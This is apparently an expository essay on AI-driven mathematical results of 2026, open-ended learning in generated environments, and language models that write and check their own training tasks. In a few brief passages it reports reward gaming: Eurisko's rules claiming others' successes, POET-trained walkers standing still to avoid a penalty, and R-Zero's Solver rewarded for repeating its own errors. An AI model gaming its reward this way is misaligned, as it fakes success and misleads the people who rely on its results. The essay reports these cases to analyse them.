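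One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns large systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b (mod p), meaning that two unknowns differ by b, counting around a clock with p hours. Random guessing satisfies about one equation in p. The conjecture is that, for a large enough p, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1 per cent of the equations when some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody has a fast method. Many problems in scheduling, routing and design are hard for the same reason, so the best known approximations for them are the best possible. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Podcast about the Topic* that the proof has a Lean certificate.

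In November OpenAI settled how fast anyone can multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 it was about 2.37. Many researchers expected it to fall towards 2, the least possible, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. The true exponent is 9/4. In October OpenAI published algorithms that approach it, and a lower bound followed. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For grids with 10,000 rows that is 500 million, compared with a trillion operations for the textbook method. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the proof, which starts with networks that check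 a list for repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could combine many such networks into a single network smaller than is possible. The Lean version of the proof covers methods that don't use division.

The same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude helped produce the proof. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report, says the Lean code is about 17.4 million lines long.

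In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. An *operator* is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling, and a subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves anything out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a complex space of finite dimension above one, every operator has an invariant line. In infinite dimensions there may be no such line. The operator that turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) has none, but the sequences that start with 0 form an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every bounded operator on ℓ², the standard infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

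Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, and it constructed an operator as a counterexample. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) sketches the construction, which begins with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every vector to zero after enough repetitions. It joins these into larger and larger systems, with small adjustments that make the sequence converge to an operator on ℓ². Mathematicians already had counterexamples on some Banach spaces that are not Hilbert spaces, so a checker had to make sure that the formal statement was about ℓ². Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the site rebuilt the proof from scratch, ran it through three independent kernels and confirmed that the statement concerns ℓ².

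Nobody, at OpenAI, Anthropic or anywhere else, knew these theorems beforehand. If the axioms of mathematics are treated as a simulator, its builders' knowledge did not limit what a machine could work out from them. But all of these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, and not only from a simulator. Their success therefore doesn't show that a program could get from Lean's axioms to the Riemann hypothesis without reading a human proof. AlphaZero did learn from the rules alone, but in games, where each match supplies a new problem at the right level of difficulty.

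### Whether the machines invent concepts

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that success of this kind is weak evidence of open-ended intelligence. They think the deepest advances come from new concepts rather than new answers. Negative numbers, entropy and the gene let people state and solve problems they couldn't before. Cao and Yang describe two obstacles for AI. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing such concepts instead of recombining existing ones. The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value may appear only later, in problems nobody can yet express.

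One ranking of systems runs from L0 to L3. Theorem-provers that work with a checker are at L1 because they search with a fixed vocabulary and a verifier that people supplied. DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own solutions into named functions and reuses them, reaches L2. No ranked system reaches L3, which would require a system to invent both its concepts and its standards.

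Cao and Yang also propose a test for a useful new concept π, given a family of tasks F and a limited budget for searching. With L(f) as the length of the shortest solution to task f that one can find within the budget, and L′(f) the same once π is available, they require

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

so that the concept saves more than it costs to define. A definition that takes ten lines and shortens each of twenty proofs from twelve lines to nine passes easily, since 190 is less than 240. They also require that π bring some tasks within reach that were not before.

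Taken literally, the two requirements interfere with each other. Cao and Yang assign an infinite length to any unsolvable task, so one such task makes the old total infinite. If every task in F is now solvable, the inequality then holds however inefficient π is. If any task is still unsolvable, the new total is infinite too and the inequality fails. Counting the savings only on tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

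Their paper came out in July, and the Unique Games proof three months later is a good test of it. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture relied on codes that rewrite a possible solution as a much longer string, so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few places. The Hadamard code turns k bits into 2ᵏ bits, while the Long Code turns them into 2 to the power 2ᵏ, a number with 309 digits when k is ten. Attempts using either code stalled. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, wrote that the new proof used a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test", in text messages that her husband, Aaronson, published.

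That is hard to reconcile with a fixed vocabulary. The code is a new object, made for a purpose, and it did what the old ones could not. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes a lecture in which Moshkovitz explained how its tree-like structure gets around the limitations of both earlier codes. Even if the model only combined symbols that Lean already allows, it can still have invented a concept. Otherwise human mathematicians don't invent concepts either, because a few axioms of set theory are enough to define nearly everything they have come up with in the past century, and much of what came before.

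Two other remarks by Moshkovitz make the case less clear. After studying the proof for several weeks, she called its innovation "Hadamard with a noise test", which sounds more like an ingenious modification of something familiar. She also suspected that a more natural, existing code might work, in which case the new one was not strictly necessary. Whether the new code is worth introducing depends on whether anybody uses it again. She did identify some ingredients of independent interest, including a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

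Some of the year's other results fit Cao and Yang's picture better. In May an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant field to refute Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This was recombination, though human mathematicians win prizes for work of that kind. In July Anthropic's model Fable found a formula that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which held that certain polynomial functions can always be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them. That objection doesn't apply to the operator on ℓ², which no search through a list of formulas would find.

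The verifier gap has held up better than the vocabulary gap. Lean can certify a theorem, but it doesn't score the theorem's importance. When Or Zamir and Ryan Williams read OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, they noticed that an intermediate step was a major result in its own right, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. That step shows that any circuit that checks a list of n items for repeats needs at least n(log n)ᵃ logic gates, for some positive a. Researchers had been looking for a bound that grows faster than n since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not drawn attention to the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on the team noticed its significance before publication.

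People also chose the 4,000 problems. Letting a program choose what to work on has gone wrong before. Cao and Yang recall Eurisko, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some of the rules it produced did well by recording other rules' successes as their own.

### What Gödel's theorem limits

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. A learner confined to one such system will never earn a reward for settling those statements.

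The *Busy Beaver* number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a simple computer with n internal states can run before stopping. BB(5) is 47,176,870. These machines follow exact rules, yet in 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value of BB(8000). By October 2026, after a series of improvements with AI assistance, Aaronson reported that the same holds for BB(230). The usual proof constructs an n-state machine that stops only if set theory contradicts itself. If the axioms could prove the value of BB(n), they could also prove that this machine never stops, and therefore that they are consistent. Gödel showed that they cannot prove their own consistency. Running the machine doesn't help, because no finite run can show that it will never stop.

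The theorem does not put machines at a disadvantage to people, since a human who accepts the same axioms can prove exactly the same theorems. Infinitely many statements also remain provable, including every Lean result described here. Mathematicians can add an axiom that decides an open question, and a program can propose one too. But if the old axioms cannot settle the question, either answer is equally consistent with them, and a proof checker will accept whichever one is added as an axiom.

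## Agents trained in endlessly generated worlds

Chess programs and programs that prove theorems in Lean each practise in one world whose rules never change. Some researchers instead let a program build new worlds while the agent learns, hoping that the agent will never run out of things to practise. They have tried this with obstacle courses, billions of small three-dimensional games and scenes that a neural network draws frame by frame. Jiang and colleagues expected learning to level off in any simulator with a fixed range, and these experiments give some idea of when that happens.

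### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended process from the point of view of an observer. A system produces a series of items, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or obstacle courses. The observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The series is *novel* if, for every t and every T after it, some still later item T′ satisfies

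E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)],

where E stands for the average. An observer who stopped studying at t would always have a bigger surprise to come. The series is *learnable* if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)],

so that further study always makes later items easier to predict. An open-ended process has both properties.

Suppose an observer who has studied the first ten obstacle courses in a series misjudges the twentieth by 3 points on average and the thirtieth by 5. The growing error is a sign of novelty. If studying the next nine courses cuts the error on the twentieth from 3 points to 1, the series also looks learnable.

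A television showing random static fails the first condition. Once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one. If someone keeps switching to random, unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it, and an alien who had mastered aerodynamics would find nothing new in it.

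Taken literally, the second condition is very strict, because a single item that teaches nothing about later ones violates it. Hughes and colleagues apply it more loosely and let a process count as open-ended up to some time horizon. They count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could then learn from. But they call it narrow, because playing Go against itself could not lead it to new science or technology.

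The definition does not refer to the physical world. A program that produced ever more intricate and learnable patterns in the Game of Life would satisfy it, even if it taught the observer nothing about chemistry. Hughes and colleagues think a superhuman system would also have to refine its knowledge "in interaction with a source of evidence". In 2024 they argued that large models trained on fixed datasets were not open-ended, because an observer who had modelled the dataset would stop being surprised. They allowed that a model might be open-ended if it recombined ideas and checked the results against an external measure of validity. The AI proofs of 2026 fit that exception, with Lean as the external measure.

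### Choosing the next environment

A program that can generate unlimited environments still has to select which ones to train an agent on. Jiang and colleagues start with an environment's *learning potential*, C(m,π), which is how much an agent with policy π stands to gain by practising in environment m. It is high when the agent doesn't yet fully succeed there but could improve quickly. What the agent learns in one environment should also be consistent with what it learns in others. For example, a red button that confirms an order in one simulated shop should not cancel an order in another.

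A search for learning potential alone would have to get through an astronomical number of malformed programs. The ones that ran would mostly be nonsense, and the search might then get stuck on variations of a single one. Jiang and colleagues therefore add two terms and look for the environment with the highest value of

C(m,π) + α Σᵢ D(m,mᵢ) − Σₖ βₖ G(m,sₖ).

D is the difference between m and each of the best environments found so far (m₁, m₂ and so on). G is the distance between m and each of the relevant tasks (s₁, s₂ and so on) that people have picked as starting points. The weights α and βₖ set how much each term counts.

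Suppose the search has three candidates for training a shopping assistant, with one earlier environment, one real task and all weights equal to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Learning potential | Difference from earlier environment | Distance from real task | Total | Total without last term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with an unfamiliar checkout | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
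| Familiar shop in new colours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Page whose links work only in prime-number order | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

With all three terms, the search picks the unfamiliar checkout. Without the last term, it picks the prime-number page, which is difficult, learnable and unlike anything the assistant has seen. That page then joins the earlier environments, and the next candidate gets a bonus for being unlike it too. Nothing steers the search back towards pages that people use, so the assistant could spend years getting better at puzzles that no customer will ever ask it to solve. The last term can also be weighted too heavily. If it counts five times as much, the totals become −0.1, 0.2 and −6.3, and the search picks a shop that the assistant already handles well.

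The last term keeps the search relevant, but it doesn't make the environments accurate. If people describe the real tasks wrongly, the search will stay close to the wrong description. Jiang and colleagues suggest that G could also penalise environments that break the laws of physics. That would remove many nonsensical environments, but it would also penalise any that contained a real law physicists have not yet discovered.

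They don't offer a way to do such a search effectively. Existing experiments each use some version of the first two terms, and mostly deal with the third by limiting what the generator can build.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) did not need the third term in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, because their generator could make only obstacle courses. A simulated two-legged walker crosses a landscape seen from the side. A small neural network, with about 2,800 adjustable numbers, controls the walker's hips and knees using readings from its joints and rangefinders. Each course has settings for stump height, gap width, the height and number of steps, and ground roughness.

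POET starts with one walker on flat ground. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make mutated copies of that course, for example with wider gaps. It keeps a copy only if a walker's first score on it is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours copies that differ most from earlier courses. Each course has its own walker, which keeps training on it. POET also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

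Three runs, each lasting about ten days on 256 processor cores, produced courses far harder than the standard test for this walker. To find out whether POET's indirect method was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had created and solved. Solving a course required a score of 230, but the best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. Raising the difficulty gradually from flat ground to the target, with the same computing budget, often worked for the easier of these courses but failed on the harder ones. POET's walkers solved them because some had learned useful skills on courses outside that gradual progression.

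In a follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found that after about 20,000 rounds, the original system stopped producing new courses that were eventually solved. Its few settings allowed only a limited range of obstacles. The researchers replaced those settings with a second small network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As mutations make this network larger, the ground can take on any shape.

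They also needed a measure of novelty that didn't depend on a list of obstacles, so they counted a course as new if it ranked the walkers in a new order. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps.

With these changes, the total rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds, which Wang and colleagues attributed to harder courses taking longer to solve. They expected the total to level off once the walker had met every kind of ground it could physically cross.

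POET's walkers learned to move without human demonstrations. Random mutation produced the obstacle courses, and the physics engine determined which movements worked. But the walkers tended to specialize in particular courses, so POET is better evidence that generated tasks can teach difficult skills than that they can teach general ones.

### Billions of small games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduces XLand, a three-dimensional simulator built to train one agent for many tasks. Its worlds contain ramps, raised floors and coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A goal combines simple relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is for the opponent not to see it. XLand generates tasks by combining such goals with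 random terrain and other players. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, and the agent earns a point for every step on which its goal is met.

Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach anything, so the training program tested each one first and used it only if the agent did better than random play but had not yet mastered it. When the researchers removed this filter, scores on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65 per cent. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations also earned rewards for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which kept them trying things out.

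The final agent earned points on 95 per cent of the tasks held back for testing, though one successful step out of 900 was enough to count. No human could have scored on the other 5 per cent, which included making an opponent pick something up. On a separate set of handwritten tasks, the agent earned at least 65 per cent of the points available.

In one hand-written test, the goal was on an upper floor with no ramp, a layout the generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. It then used a gadget that freezes objects to hold the slab in place, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may have had no plan, and may just move objects around when it doesn't know what to do. Either way, its behaviour worked in a layout outside the generator's range, though the physics was the same as in training.

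In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team then gave each game its own extra rules and hid some of them from the player. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The new agent, AdA, plays the same game several times in a row. Its weights stay fixed but its memory carries over, so it can try combinations in the first attempts and use what it learns in later ones. This is the slot-machine strategy on a much larger scale, and AdA has to learn how objects behave rather than only how often a lever pays.

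AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as fast as human players, though the humans complained of control lag that may have lowered their scores.

Some gaps in AdA's ability match gaps in its training. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. XLand's engine allowed such situations, but they arose too rarely for AdA to learn to handle them. KataGo lost to encirclements for the same reason.

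Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better than those trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. But simple tasks could hold back a larger network even when there were plenty of them. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's new abilities started to level off after about a month of training because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was not large enough. They conclude that AdA was open-ended for about a month.

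AdA learned without recordings of human play, so its habit of experimenting came from its own training. Its designers supplied the shapes, the colours and the kinds of rule that could exist. AdA discovered laws only in the limited sense that it could work out which of those possible rules applied in a particular game. All its tests took place inside XLand, so they show a general way of learning within one engine, but not whether it would work in another.

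### Environments that a language model writes

If a generator runs out of building blocks, another program can write new ones. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The model reads descriptions of tasks that agents have already learned or failed, proposes a new one in words, and then writes the Python code for the world, the reward and a check for success. It compares each proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interesting. The system relies on what the model has learned from human writing about what people find worthwhile, instead of Jiang and colleagues' distance formulas.

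The agents control a simulated R2-D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. After they learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model designed a bridge with both. When an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the model designed later platform tasks without pushing.

The longest run had 200 rounds and produced a wide variety of tasks, including some with moving platforms, buttons and levers, which were absent from the three starting examples. To save time, the researchers trained no agents in this run and assumed that every task could be solved. In one of five shorter runs with real training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. Human judges agreed with the automatic check for success only 72.7 per cent of the time, so some of those 16 successes may be wrong. The number of interesting tasks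 solved was still rising when the runs ended, so its limit is unknown.

OMNI-EPIC is a simulator that expands without new data from the world. Most of the novelty comes from the human data used to train its language model. All its tasks run on PyBullet, an existing physics engine, so they can't involve physics that PyBullet leaves out. Faldor and colleagues hope to remove this limit by letting the model write whole simulators. Their goal is *Darwin Completeness*, the ability to create any possible learning environment, and they note that Python can express any environment that a computer can run.

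As with the Game of Life, someone or something still has to find the right environment. OMNI-EPIC also trained a separate specialist for each task, usually starting from one that had learned a similar task. Faldor and colleagues present no evidence that the specialists' skills generalise.

### Worlds drawn by a neural network

DeepMind's Genie models, which produce worlds without a physics engine or scene-specific code, have improved quickly in some ways. Genie 2, released in late 2024, retained what lay out of view for only about ten seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), and it was too slow to use in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a version that generates 24 frames per second and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. Users can also change the world while they are in it by typing an instruction,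 a feature called "promptable world events" in NeurIPS's keynote abstract, *Genie 3*.

The time that generated worlds stay consistent has not increased steadily since then. Google released Project Genie in January 2026, and Mint reports that its scenes last no more than 60 seconds before they start to break down. For Genie 4, which DeepMind unveiled in October 2026, The Indian Express gives a limit of two minutes. Companies may limit a public product to save money, so these figures don't show that the technology got worse. A game in XLand also lasts two minutes, but XLand can restart exactly the same game, with the same hidden rules, as often as the agent needs. The AdA experiments relied on this.

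Other limits affect what an agent could learn. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3 restricts the actions an agent can take and doesn't simulate several agents reliably, which rules out most of the multiplayer games in XLand. According to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, legible text often appears only when the prompt contains it, and a shopping assistant would learn little in a shop without readable prices.

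Events out of view are harder to simulate. According to Mint, when Project Genie generates one aisle of a supermarket, the next aisle doesn't exist until the user walks into it. A hand-written simulator can keep track of a pan on a stove in another room and let the food burn. A model that tracks only what is in view can't do this, so an agent trained in it has no reason to go back and check the pan. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, tries to avoid this problem with Marble, which creates the whole three-dimensional space at the start. Several users can then share the space, and it stays the same when they look away.

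Physical errors in generated worlds are hard to measure because a tester usually has to judge from the images alone whether, for example, a ball bounced correctly. An agent training in such a world also can't tell a real physical regularity from a mistake in the images.

DeepMind has nevertheless trained an agent in Genie's worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that converses with a user and carries out instructions in many three-dimensional games. The agent could also act in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, and it then improved at tasks there using only experience it had generated itself.

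SIMA 2's skills therefore carried over from video games to very different worlds, which is more than the experiments with POET or XLand showed. But SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already learned from a vast amount of human data, and much of the agent's generality may come from that data. Practice in Genie's worlds added some skill, but the developers measured the gain in worlds of the same kind, and they describe applying such skills to robots as a future possibility.

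Another weakness is that SIMA 2 keeps only a limited record of its recent interactions so that it can react quickly. Shopping for ingredients and then cooking a meal would be a poor exercise for it in Genie, because neither the agent nor the simulated world would still hold information about the shop by the time the cooking began.

### Practising in a model of Minecraft

The Dreamer agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. Two of them played Minecraft with the goal of finding a diamond. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires making a series of increasingly advanced tools first. Each attempt takes place in a new, randomly generated world.

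In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent began with no knowledge of Minecraft and no recordings of people playing it. It played the game, trained its world model on what happened, practised in the model and then returned to the game. Every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about two months of continuous play at normal speed. All the training data came from the agent's own play, and further play could correct any mistake in its model.

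Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), practised Minecraft only inside a world model, which its developers had trained on recordings of people playing. The model had two billion parameters. In the real game, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to find diamonds after learning entirely from recordings. It also did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had used 100 times as much data.

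If Minecraft is treated as the world and the network as its simulator, Dreamer 4 trained entirely in the simulator and acquired an ability that worked outside it. It also outperformed agents that only imitated the recorded players, so it learned something from the practice itself. The simulator was far from complete. It works with 192 frames at a time, or just under ten seconds of play, yet Dreamer 4 used it to learn a task that takes people 20 minutes. A short memory may matter less in Minecraft than in a supermarket, because much of what a player has collected stays visible at the bottom of the screen.

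All of Dreamer 4's information about Minecraft still came from the recordings. If the game's developers had added a new ore after the last recording, the earlier agent could have dug into it by accident while playing and found out what it was good for. Dreamer 4 could have practised in its model for years without coming across the ore, unless somebody had played the new version and added the recording to its data.

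## Language models that write their own tasks and environments

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds inside a model of Minecraft, but people chose the goal and supplied the recordings. Since 2025, several groups have tested how much of this help a language model can do without by having it write its own exercises, attempt them and learn from having its answers checked. Other groups use one language model as the environment in which another practises. Both methods improve models at first. How long the improvement lasts depends a good deal on what checks the answers and whether the model receives new information from outside the system.

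### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it wrote itself. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and an output. The model proposes the program and input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The training system then hides one part, and the same model has to work it out from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The researchers supplied only one starting puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have managed without it.

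In one puzzle the model proposed, a program takes a list of numbers and a target. It adds up the list step by step, looks for two running totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. On the proposed input it returned 1. Given only the program and this output, the model then had to find an input that gives 1. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, which failed because the running totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After three more failures it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the program returns the earlier one, 1. The original input was different, but any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

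As solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. As proposer, it gets 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if r is 0 or 1. If the solver succeeds in three of eight attempts at the running-totals puzzle, the proposer's reward is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. In both roles, training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The puzzle is also stored as an example, and in later rounds the model sees a few stored examples and has to propose something different.

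This reward is highest for the hardest puzzles that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875.

The training raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the puzzles were about code. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more, with an increase of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests that resembled the puzzles, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. A Llama model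 with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained when trained on problems that people had collected.

Python serves here as a reliable check, like the rules of chess or a proof checker, because running a program shows exactly what it returns. The researchers call this grounding, but in the stricter sense of the term it is only verification, because Python adds no data from outside the world of programs.

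### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

An interpreter can't check the answers to most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one in *R-Zero*. They started with two copies of a language model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct.

If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

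1 − 2|p − ½|,

less a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Agreement among six answers out of ten earns 0.8 before the penalty, and unanimous agreement earns nothing. The Solver trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agree, and its reward is for giving the majority answer.

A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests in three rounds, and its average on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2. In the fourth round, its mathematics score dropped to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and one with 1.7 billion gained almost nothing after the first. The larger models declined later than the smallest one, but all three still scored higher than at the start.

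Huang and colleagues checked the Solver's majority answers against GPT-4o's and found that 79 per cent were right in the first round and 63 per cent in the third. Over those rounds the Challenger wrote harder questions, as intended. Whenever the majority answer was wrong, the Solver earned rewards for repeating its own mistake.

Training on a majority vote can still improve a model. If the model finds the right answer in six attempts out of ten, rewarding the majority answer may raise that to nine or ten. This makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve more often than not, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the attempts share.

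### Model collapse

Models can deteriorate when they learn from their own output. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, and called the result *model collapse*. Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of all text, and each model learns word frequencies from 100 words written by its predecessor. The chance that the word is absent from those 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it is absent, the next model never uses it, and neither does any later model.

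Errors also accumulate. In one test, a small language model had to continue a passage about medieval church architecture. By the ninth generation, its output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The damage was worst when generated text replaced the real text completely. When Shumailov's group kept a random tenth of the original text in every generation, the models declined much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where each generation added its output to the existing data. They worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, which fits a simple formula to noisy data. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new data join the old, the noise from generation i has a weight of only 1/i, and the total error never exceeds

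1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model, however long the process continues.

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues trained models on generated matrix calculations and news summaries. They found that a verifier could prevent collapse by selecting the better examples, even if the verifier made mistakes.

R-Zero differs from these experiments because its Solver learns from rewards instead of simply copying text. But it too trains on its own output without any real data, and only the model itself checks its answers. Later work on self-generated questions has tried to address these problems with better checks and outside data.

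### Checking the questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds to see what happens after performance peaks. Their model started at 46.2 on mathematics tests, reached 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth. In that round, the majority answer was right for only 2 per cent of the questions that had a proper answer.

Many questions had no correct answer, because they left out a necessary condition or contradicted themselves. Using GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge, the researchers found that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse: only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. The filter selects questions on which the Solver's answers partly disagree, which can happen because a question is usefully difficult or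 because it makes no sense.

To measure the harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid. They trained another copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions. The first copy finished at 46.5 and the second at 49.9.

The questions had also become repetitive. By the fifth round, three types of question made up about 60 per cent of a sample. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so the Challenger could avoid most of it by changing the numbers or the notation. The penalty counted questions of the most common type as 22 separate groups.

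The researchers' own system, R-Quest, trains the Solver to reject invalid questions. It also uses an unchanged copy of the starting model to compare each new question with eight others from the same batch. A question that matches any of them earns no reward. If a tenth of the batch is of the same type, the probability that a question matches none of the eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. If three tenths are, it drops to about 6 per cent. Comparing each question with sixteen others made the questions more varied but the model worse, perhaps because it also discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

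R-Quest scored higher than R-Zero's best in each of ten rounds. When the researchers removed the validity check, the late collapse returned. Removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline.

The evidence that R-Quest prevents the collapse is stronger than the evidence that it removes the plateau. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and five more rounds raised that by only 0.3 points. The loop also uses outside help. The Solver learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled, and it reviewed some of those examples in every round.

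Other groups have extended the loop to images and to search tools. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a role that writes code to draw pictures, so that a model can train on its own questions about images. This training improved the model's scores on a range of visual reasoning tests. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that look up answers with a search tool. These agents matched and sometimes beat strong agents trained with supervision, without using any curated questions and answers for training.

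### Questions drawn from documents

The other remedy is to bring in real data. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes questions about documents, mostly web pages on mathematics and other subjects, and takes the correct answers from them. As solver, it answers the questions without seeing the documents. The proposer therefore has information that the solver lacks, and the correct answer no longer depends on a vote.

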